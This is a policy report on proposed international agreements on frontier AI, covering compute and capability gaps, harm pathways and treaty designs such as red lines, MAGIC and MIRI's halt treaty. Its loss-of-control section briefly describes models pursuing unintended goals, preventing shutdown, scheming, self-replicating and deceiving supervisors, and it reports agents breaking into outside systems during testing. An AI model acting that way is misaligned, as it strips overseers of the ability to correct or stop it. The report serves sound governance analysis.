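# Goals of international agreements on advanced AI: non-proliferation, safety standards or a halt

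## What is an international agreement on advanced AI meant to prevent?

An international agreement on advanced AI would be a commitment among states about how, or whether, their companies and laboratories may build the most capable AI systems. Researchers and campaigners have proposed many such agreements since 2023. Some would prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Others would slow development, limit who may build the strongest systems, or hold every developer to the same safety rules. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews these proposals and describes the worries behind them, which are that people will use AI to do great harm or will lose the ability to control it. Other advocates worry at least as much about how competition to build such systems will affect relations between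 states, and about who will hold the power that the systems confer.

### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Today's frontier models grew out of chatbots and can now write and run software, use a web browser and work for hours as "agents", taking many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one.

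Developers build such a model in two stages. In pre-training, they have a network of numbers, called weights, repeatedly predict what comes next in a very large body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly after each wrong guess. In post-training, they give the model tasks and reinforce whatever earned a good score. Post-training used to be a minor step and is now the larger part of the work. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share would fall from 67% to 7%.

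Advanced AI runs on specialised chips, chiefly Nvidia's, in very large data centres. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. Researchers call this pattern scaling laws, but it is only an observed regularity and may not last. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argues that chips are also the input that sets countries apart in AI. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and laboratories in both countries pre-train on largely the same internet text, but neither makes up for a shortage of chips.

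Governments can count or withhold chips more easily than data or ideas, because chips are physical and few firms make them. That is why so many rules and proposals use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). Thresholds become outdated because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations.

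Anyone with a model's weights and enough hardware can run and alter it. Most American companies keep their weights on their own servers and sell access, while most of the leading Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models for anyone to download. Nobody can recall these open-weight models once thousands of people have copied them, which shapes much of the argument about what an agreement can do.

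### Who builds them

Every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into one index of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the leading developers, with Meta close behind. In China the main developers are large technology firms (Alibaba, Tencent, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok) and a few start-ups, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu.

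Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself. That ratio is about seven to one, while 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives sixteen to one. China's chip industry is unlikely to close this gap soon, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI's median estimate is that about a third of China's compute had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, but the range is very wide, from the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI also calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The companies that train frontier models used only a minority of the total,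 according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

The two countries are much closer in capability. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) similarly found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The gap may have grown since then. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, written in late 2026, reports that tighter rules on chip rental and new defences against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) could stretch it to nine months. On the index the article cites, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1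 Pro, scores 47.

For the purposes of an agreement, a lag of roughly half a year is a better working number than the widely quoted 2.7% gap in test scores. Lee Kwang-hyung, a former president of the South Korean university KAIST, says the gap has effectively disappeared, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March. But a model that scores only slightly lower can still take half a year to catch up. The figure also predates the American releases of the following summer and autumn.

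### The paths to harm

Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways that people cannot correct. It could arise from post-training, in which developers reinforce behaviour that scores well rather than writing a model's goals into it directly. Behaviour can score well for the wrong reasons, so a model may come to pursue something its developers did not want. People can notice this in a weak model and retrain it or switch it off, but a model that is good enough at the relevant skills could prevent them from doing so. Scholefield and colleagues reproduce a list of such skills from the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey with contributors from 33 countries. The list includes scheming, persuasion, awareness of its own situation, hacking, copying itself to other machines, and AI development.

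The last item on that list worries many people most because it could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. If that makes progress much faster, people will have less time to find faults in one generation before the next arrives. Experts disagree about whether the full sequence would ever happen, but its early steps have looked less hypothetical since the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into outside systems during testing.

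Misuse is people deliberately using AI to do harm. People who want to cripple a hospital's network or make a pathogen usually lack the skill, but a capable model supplies part of it, so more people become able to do the damage. The evidence is strongest for hacking. In July 2026, CAISI in the US and the UK AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, about twenty hours' work for a human expert. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the attack in one attempt out of ten. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack. But Moonshot was about to publish the weights, and anyone who runs an open-weight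 model on their own machines can get round its safeguards.

Open-weight models soon gain hacking skills that only a few closed models had at first. UK AISI estimates that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months in 2025. The case is more inferential for biological weapons. Scholefield and colleagues relay researcher Luca Righetti's caution that a model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

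A race between developers makes both of these outcomes more likely, though it does no damage by itself. Testing a model and fixing the problems found takes weeks or months, and a company that skips this work releases its product first. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy forum AI Safety Connect, writes in *AI race needs a brake pedal* (The Korea Times) that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model requires extra caution, and that they move these thresholds as competition intensifies. Governments face the same temptation, and each may refuse to take precautions first even if it would prefer that both sides take them.

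An agreement may also be meant to prevent war between the rivals. A government that believes its adversary is months away from an overwhelming military advantage has a reason to act before then, by sabotaging data centres or using force. This is an inference from how states behave, and no public case involving AI confirms it. Military use of AI could also lead to war. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025) describes how armed forces already use AI in targeting, planning and intelligence analysis, with reported uses in Gaza and Ukraine. If machines propose targets faster than officers can check them, a mistake is more likely to escalate a conflict. The United States and China took a small step against the worst version of this risk in November 2024, when they agreed that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons.

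Concentration of power is the hardest of these concerns to define. Rulers and companies have always depended on large numbers of people who could refuse to cooperate, such as soldiers, clerks and engineers. AI that does their work would reduce that dependence, and the few who control it could do things that nobody else could stop. In American debate, the fear is usually that a rival country will gain this power. 80,000 Hours, which favours slowing down, describes the opposing worry that if only the United States slowed, an authoritarian government might be the one to build history's most powerful technology. But an agreement could also concentrate power. Lee suspects that some calls for restraint come from market leaders protecting their position, since rules that arrive before latecomers have caught up favour those already in front. A treaty that lets some countries build advanced AI and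 forbids others could have a similar effect.

### How likely experts think the worst outcomes are

The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 states that some experts think loss of control could end in "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity", and that experts disagree about how likely or how near such scenarios are. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies current AI, has estimated a 10 to 20% chance that advanced AI ends humanity within thirty years, a figure Miailhe quoted in The Korea Times in September 2026. There are no past cases from which to calculate such a probability, so it is best read as the considered judgement of one well-informed person.

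Others with similar information are unconvinced. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, in 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues say there is empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but that it is less clear how much this would speed up capabilities or whether it would pose severe risks. They are not certain that slowing development would do more good than harm, partly because governments may regulate badly. They still want governments to prepare, through measures that would have few downsides if the danger never came. Their position leaves room for some cooperation between states, but a treaty that required large sacrifices would need more confidence than they have.

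### Why one country's rules may fall short

Scholefield and colleagues collect the usual reasons for thinking that American law could not deal with the problem alone, even if the United States makes nearly all frontier models. AI hardware has a global supply chain, so checking who is training which models will probably require international cooperation. The harm also crosses borders, since an attacker in one country can use a model from a second against a hospital in a third. And a state that restrains its own developers may lose the lead to a state that does not.

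This last point dominates the debate in Washington. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing", which means slowing progress without stopping it so that safety work can keep up. Qian quotes his caveat that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, had put that lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). On this view, the United States could slow down alone for a few months without falling behind, but a longer slowdown would need a deal.

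The calculation assumes that Chinese laboratories would keep the same pace if American ones slowed. There are good reasons to doubt this, because Chinese laboratories learn from American models by distillation, copy methods that American companies have already proven, and rent or smuggle American chips. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China, now six to seven months behind, would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if it could not follow so closely. If American laboratories slowed, Chinese ones would have less to follow. The article concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China.

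The United States may well stay ahead if it holds back, but a country can keep its lead and still suffer from a model that someone else has published. If Chinese companies go on releasing model weights half a year behind the frontier, American restraint delays the moment when a dangerous capability becomes available to everyone but does not prevent it. The case for an agreement is therefore stronger when the aim is to prevent misuse, or to slow down for longer than the American lead, than when it is to pause for a few months.

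### Treaties, declarations and pledges

Governments and companies can promise restraint in several ways, which differ in what happens when someone breaks the promise. A treaty binds the states that join it under international law. Those states then normally pass domestic laws that their companies must obey, and the treaty can provide for reporting, inspection and penalties. Treaties often begin without strict obligations. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer contained definitions and a forum for comparing data but no limits on chemicals. The Montreal Protocol added binding cuts two years later.

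A political declaration states what governments intend but creates no legal duty. In September 2024, 63 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" on the responsible use of AI by armed forces. China, India and Israel attended the summit in Seoul but declined to sign. Declarations are quick to make because they commit governments to little. Negotiating a firmer agreement can take years. States have discussed autonomous weapons under an existing arms convention since 2013, and Palayer and Bruun report that more than a decade later they had yet to agree on a definition of these weapons.

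Voluntary company pledges, such as the thresholds AI companies set for themselves, are weaker still. Each company decides what its threshold is and whether a model has crossed it, and it can change the threshold when a competitor moves ahead.

As of December 2026, no binding international agreement limits the development of frontier models. The Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on AI is a treaty, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Existing limits come from national or EU law and from non-binding commitments by governments and companies.

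## What goals have been proposed, and how should they be judged?

Without a binding agreement, researchers, campaigners and politicians have proposed quite different commitments for states in papers, open letters and draft treaties. Sorting the proposals by what they would restrict is useful because the restrictions determine which companies would have to change their plans and what inspectors would have to look for.

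Some proposals restrict what anyone may build. A prohibition bans a particular kind of system, while a halt stops developers from training more capable models, everywhere or above a compute threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty for a halt. Pacing slows development but doesn't limit what developers may eventually build. Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called the warnings about AI that week irresponsible.

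A non-proliferation agreement restricts who may build advanced AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Safety standards apply to every developer and restrict how they work. On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". According to *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026), they want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators access, and UN members to consider a new institution to set standards.

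Red lines ban only particular uses or behaviours of AI. The best-known appeal for them is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, run by two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society. Under a joint project, people may build the strongest systems only within one international institution. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) is an early and unusually strict proposal of this kind. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do.

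| Goal | What the agreement restricts | Example | Who proposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition or halt | What anyone may build | Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | Future of Life Institute |
| Pacing | How fast capabilities grow | Call for a slowdown (September 2026) | Dario Amodei, Anthropic |
| Non-proliferation | Who may build | Secure Chips Agreement (2025) | Belfield |
| Safety standards | How developers build, test and release | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026) | Alexander Stubb and Jonas Gahr Støre |
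| Red lines | Which uses and behaviours are acceptable | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (September 2025) | CeSIA and The Future Society |
| Joint project | Where the strongest systems are built | Multinational AGI Consortium (2023) | Hausenloy and colleagues |

Most proposals combine several of these goals. Belfield wants domestic regulation, an inspection agency and an American-led joint project alongside the chip agreement. The consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues describe would work only if everyone outside it accepted a halt.

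### The call to prohibit superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published its statement on 22 October 2025. In its one operative sentence, the signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". They want it to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build such a system safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. The statement does not specify who would impose the prohibition or who would certify that scientists agree.

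The statement and its press release define superintelligence differently, and treaty negotiators would have to choose between the two definitions. The statement's introduction describes systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, a threshold that developers would reach sooner.

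The letter drew attention mainly because of who signed it. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the Duke and Duchess of Sussex alongside Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. Other signatories included Hinton and fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and a priest who advises the Pope on AI. By July 2026 the letter had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from the same petition on the campaign site Ekō.

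Not all signatories read the letter the same way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. The institute also released a poll in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, its president, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure seems to come from another result in the poll, that only 5% supported the present, unregulated state of AI development. Someone can dislike the lack of regulation without wanting a prohibition, so 64% is the better measure of support for the letter.

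OpenAI's leaders have since moved some way towards the letter. In a post of 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They want AI laboratories to agree on how far their systems may surpass people, and to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new capability threshold. The limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows. This is closer to a standard that is strictest for the most capable systems than to a prohibition, and the companies themselves would agree on it.

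### Red lines

A red line is a specific prohibition that holds under all circumstances. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. It opened at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, and by July 2026 it had over 300, as well as more than 90 organisations. The signatories include eleven former heads of state and ministers and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as a company, which is rarer than employees signing as individuals.

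*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, distinguishes red lines on uses from red lines on behaviours. A red line on uses binds the people who deploy or operate a system, while a red line on behaviours requires the developer to build the system so that it never does the forbidden thing, even if a user tells it to. Impersonation could fall under either. Under a rule on uses, a fraudster who has a model pose as somebody's bank manager breaks the law, but the model may be capable of the impersonation. Under a rule on behaviours, the developer is already at fault if anyone can get the model to claim that it is human.

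The campaign does not endorse any particular list, but its organisers offer examples. They suggest banning the use of AI for social scoring, mass surveillance, generating child sexual abuse material and deciding to launch nuclear weapons. They would also ban systems that behave in certain ways, such as helping people develop weapons of mass destruction, or copying or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorisation. Finally, they suggest a "termination principle", under which nobody may develop a system that people could not shut down immediately after losing control of it.

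National regulators would enforce the list through licences, audits and penalties for companies, and an international body could check compliance, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. The organisers argue that red lines are the minimum rivals can agree on, since even hostile governments want to avoid disasters that would also affect them. They point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. Amodei made a similar case to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. According to ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026), he proposed starting with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons.

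The chemical weapons precedent is less useful for red lines on AI behaviours than for red lines on uses. Inspectors can weigh a stockpile, but a model may show a prohibited behaviour only when given a particular prompt, and attackers search for such prompts. According to the OECD essay, developers of many current language models probably could not prove that their systems will stay within a red line. It argues that they should have to redesign those systems, just as a would-be operator of a nuclear plant must show in advance that a meltdown is extremely unlikely. If governments enforced this strictly, it would keep most of today's models off the market, and the red line would have much the same effect as a halt. If they accepted good test results instead of proof, the red line would in effect be a safety standard.

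The deadline is close, and the organisers' own plan for the end of 2026 is more modest than their appeal. It asks only for a UN resolution or a ministerial statement that would open negotiations. The closest governments have come is the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) of 9 November, whose signatories promise to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that it contains no shared risk limits, and CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth.

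### One joint project

Hausenloy and colleagues propose that a single institution, MAGIC, train advanced models and that such training be illegal everywhere else. They worry that evaluating a finished model may come too late, because a system could gain dangerous abilities during training. Member states would order cloud-computing companies to block any training run outside MAGIC above 10²⁴ FLOP, and would check one another's enforcement. They would also refuse to export advanced chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules.

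That threshold was strict even in 2023. Belfield puts the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the threshold. The moratorium would have stopped companies from training even another GPT-4.

Researchers at MAGIC would first try to match the capabilities of existing models with designs they could prove safe. If that worked, they would raise capability slowly, and if a proof failed they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Only a few selected scientists would do this research, under background checks and secrecy agreements, on machines with no internet connection in a neutral country such as Singapore. Many countries could join the moratorium, and all member states would share the results, beginning with scientific and medical discoveries from narrow systems. Companies could go on developing narrow systems, for example to read medical scans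 or detect fraud.

The paper acknowledges several weaknesses in its plan. One central laboratory might make slower progress on safety than many independent ones, so the paper suggests a network of fewer than ten as a fallback. The research could also backfire, since a method for getting the same ability out of a smaller model would make the largest models much stronger if it leaked. There is also little empirical evidence for the safer designs on which the plan depends. The paper sets aside the hardest part, which is whether governments would ever agree to the plan.

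Later versions change the thresholds and the membership. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) combines MAGIC with a global cap on compute. Scholefield and colleagues describe a treaty by Tolga Bilge that would allow only a joint laboratory to train models above 10²³ FLOP and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Duncan Cass-Beggs and others would use levels of risk instead of FLOP. A joint laboratory would work above a "tolerable" level, and nobody could go past an "unacceptable" level until adequate controls existed.

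The most detailed recent version is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could take most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need the support of at least five other founders. All the founders would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres. China could join later, and the plan leaves Taiwan off the list of founders partly to make that more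 likely.

The Forethought plan would start by speeding up AI development, paying for training runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. The aim is to build a lead big enough to slow down safely when the most dangerous stage arrives. MAGIC's designers wanted to start slowly, from models that already existed. An American government seems more likely to accept the Forethought plan, because it gives the United States cheaper financing, secure chip supplies and control of daily decisions. But the plan might do little to stop a race if China declined to join, as its author acknowledges.

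A joint project could also gain enormous power. One companion note in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, if progress afterwards were fast enough. As a remedy, it proposes a coalition of democracies under explicitly temporary arrangements. Another note suggests that a project should monopolise only the most dangerous abilities, chiefly AI research, and leave useful ones such as forecasting open to everyone, but it leaves open whether that is technically possible.

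### Criteria for judging an agreement

Supporters of each goal tend to praise the thing it does well. Eight questions make the proposals easier to compare.

An agreement should first specify which risks it covers. A ban on designing biological weapons with AI would reduce one form of misuse but not the risk of losing control of AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that states would have to agree on why they are limiting AI as well as on the limits, and that their concerns could range from human extinction to unemployment.

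It also matters whether an agreement binds the leading developers. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign Stubb and Støre's call. France signed its own Paris Call, along with five other countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The American companies' signatures are only voluntary pledges.

The next criterion is whether anyone can check compliance. This requires an unambiguous rule and evidence that convinces parties that distrust each other. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the leading international proposals, including Belfield's, rely on tools that are not yet good enough for regulators to use, such as chips that measure their own computation and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules.

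A fourth question is whether rivals gain by joining. Belfield would reward members with access to chips. Forethought would offer cheap access to the project's models and a share of the profits to countries that stop frontier training, and would cut the rest off from trade in AI. A government has to be better off inside the agreement both when it signs and years later, when it may be close to catching up. Where members cannot physically stop one another's projects, Finke expects them to comply mainly to protect their reputations, which may be too weak a motive.

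Every restriction delays or prevents some benefits, such as new medicines or economic growth. How much is lost depends heavily on what is banned. A ban on superintelligence alone would give up nothing that exists today, but a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would have stopped much of the industry's work in 2023.

An agreement must also keep working as AI technology advances. Finke points out that better data and algorithms would keep improving AI even under a cap on training compute. Scholefield and colleagues found that proposed thresholds for regulation ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold spread, and that suggested revision schedules ranged from once a year to every couple of months, a pace diplomats rarely match. Belfield accepts that the case for all four of his institutions would be much weaker if algorithms improved greatly or if developers learned to spread a training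 run over many sites.

An agreement should also be judged by whether it concentrates power in a few states or companies. This complaint has already arisen without a treaty. When OpenAI, Anthropic and Google discussed setting up a body to write safety standards for the industry, Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel", CNA reported. Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. A good test is whether those the agreement restricts can overrule the people who run it.

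Finally, an agreement needs a way to end, or at least to loosen. Finke examined earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, naval forces and the environment, and found that none specifies when it would end because it had achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mostly cover states that want to leave early. This gap matters more for AI because most proposals expect development to resume. The superintelligence letter does state two conditions, but nobody is responsible for deciding when they have been met.

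Some of these questions matter more than others. Large sacrifices may be justified, and members can update an outdated threshold, but an agreement that leaves out the main danger or the main developers has little value.

The answers can also conflict. A red line against "power-seeking" by AI systems would come close to what negotiators fear if they want to prevent loss of control, but testers would struggle to apply it. An AI agent that asks for more computing power to finish a user's task is gaining resources, and so, in a sense, is one that writes a persuasive email. The OECD essay suggests defining power-seeking as actions that leave a system much more able to achieve its goals in future, which is more precise but would still catch a good deal of ordinary work.

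A ban on unauthorised self-replication would be far easier to check, because investigators could look for copies of a model's weights on machines where they do not belong. But a system could escape control without copying itself, for example by deceiving the people who supervise it. Because the ban would cover only unauthorised acts, it would also allow a company to deliberately use its models to build their successors, even though recursive self-improvement is one of the developments that worry the negotiators most.

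## How would an agreement to halt frontier training work?

Four researchers at MIRI, a Californian non-profit, have drafted the most detailed agreement for a halt. Two of MIRI's leaders argued in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty of fifteen articles and explains the reasoning and historical precedents behind them. The researchers offer the text as an example for negotiators to adapt and describe its numbers as best guesses.

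### Purpose and governance

Under Article I, each member state would promise not to develop superintelligence, to stop anyone in its territory from doing so, and to avoid activities that "materially advance" towards it. The treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely wait to see whether a system met that definition, so if a developer breaks the limits on training without permission, the other members may assume that it is trying to build superintelligence, whatever it says about its intentions.

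The authors base the case for so broad a duty on two judgements. They think nobody knows how to make a system far more capable than people reliably pursue human goals, and that developers are not on course to find out in time. They also think nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it. If both judgements are right, governments have to stop well short of the danger, and the authors want them to stop before anyone builds AI that could take over AI research. They expect the halt to last as long as the safety problems remain unsolved, possibly for decades.

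The halt would have to cover the whole world. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China paused, a developer elsewhere would catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want the two countries to lead a coalition of as many states as possible.

The United States and China would also run the agreement. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and each could veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would adjust the thresholds and coordinate inspections. Other members could suggest amendments, but the Council's agreement would be enough for an amendment to take effect. The stated reasons are the need for quick decisions and the influence that the two powers would have anyway. Still, most of the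 states that the treaty restricts could not overrule the Council. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the treaty that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a council of fifteen members, ten of them elected, that decides most questions by majority vote. That would give smaller states more of a say, but a majority could outvote the United States or China, and neither is likely to accept that.

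### The limits on training

Member states would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit. Anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without asking permission.

A developer would need permission for each training run between the two thresholds. Before starting, it would have to submit its code, its training data and an estimate of the FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on-site, would each have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and the Technical Body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if its abilities looked worrying. A Japanese university training a mid-sized model in Osaka would thus need a Chinese official's consent. The version that accompanies the book is more lenient, since a developer could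 go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days.

Governments could not recall existing models whose weights have been published, but substantially improving one takes a large cluster of chips, which governments can find. The draft therefore bans any further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. This lower limit matters because developers now put much of their computing power into post-training.

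To enforce these limits, states would have 120 days to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in declared facilities, where inspectors could check how it is used. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares such a cluster to the equipment of a well-funded university laboratory. Companies would still own their chips and could use them remotely. Chip factories would keep operating under supervision, although the Council could limit how many AI chips they make each year.

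Much AI use and development would remain legal. People could keep using the chatbots and coding agents that exist when the treaty takes effect. Researchers could develop systems for specific tasks, such as diagnosing disease, discovering drugs or driving cars, and the Technical Body could let some of these projects exceed the 10²⁴ limit. Hobbyists with a few powerful chips at home would notice little change.

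### What a compute cap buys, and for how long

A medium-sized data centre can reach a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP within days. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, does 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in total and would reach the cap in 250,000 seconds, or just under three days. Scher and colleagues get 1.2 days for a cluster of the same size because they assume that each chip does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At the 2025 price, 10,000 H100s cost roughly $300 million, which many companies and most governments could afford. Keeping developers below the cap therefore depends on supervising the chips.

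The limit of 16 chips follows from the same arithmetic. Under the paper's assumptions, someone with an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would need two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴.

Any such threshold becomes less effective as developers find better ways to arrange a network, choose its training data and run post-training. Researchers call these improvements algorithmic progress. The draft uses an estimate from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, which covered pre-training between 2012 and 2023, that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. Progress now looks faster. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the results of many tests on a single scale, compares them with the compute used to train each model, and finds that the compute needed for the same capability falls about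 sixfold a year.

At that rate, a fixed cap would allow 36 times as much effective compute after two years (6 × 6). A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then produce roughly what 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP produces today, which is more than OpenAI used for GPT-4. A job that now takes the 16 unmonitored chips two years would take them about 20 days.

The decline could be steeper still. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares the most compute-efficient models of 2023 to 2025 at each level of capability and finds that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A commenter on LessWrong objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive the result. Their developers probably used far more compute than they needed, so later models could easily match them with less. The objection is fair if the aim is to measure how fast the best methods improve. But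 a treaty body would also want to know how soon someone under the cap could match an existing model, including a wasteful one.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | What a 10²⁴ FLOP run would match after two years, in today's terms | Time until a 10²² FLOP run matches today's 10²⁴ run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Scher and colleagues | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | Epoch AI | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.6 years |
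| 16 times | MIRI, low end | 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | MIRI, high end | 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.1 years |

The last two columns extend each rate forward unchanged. Researchers measured these rates while companies were spending freely on ever larger experiments, and a halt would end that spending.

A cap on compute would slow AI progress by an uncertain amount. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80% of that progress to algorithms. If that estimate is right, a cap on compute alone would leave the larger source of progress in place.

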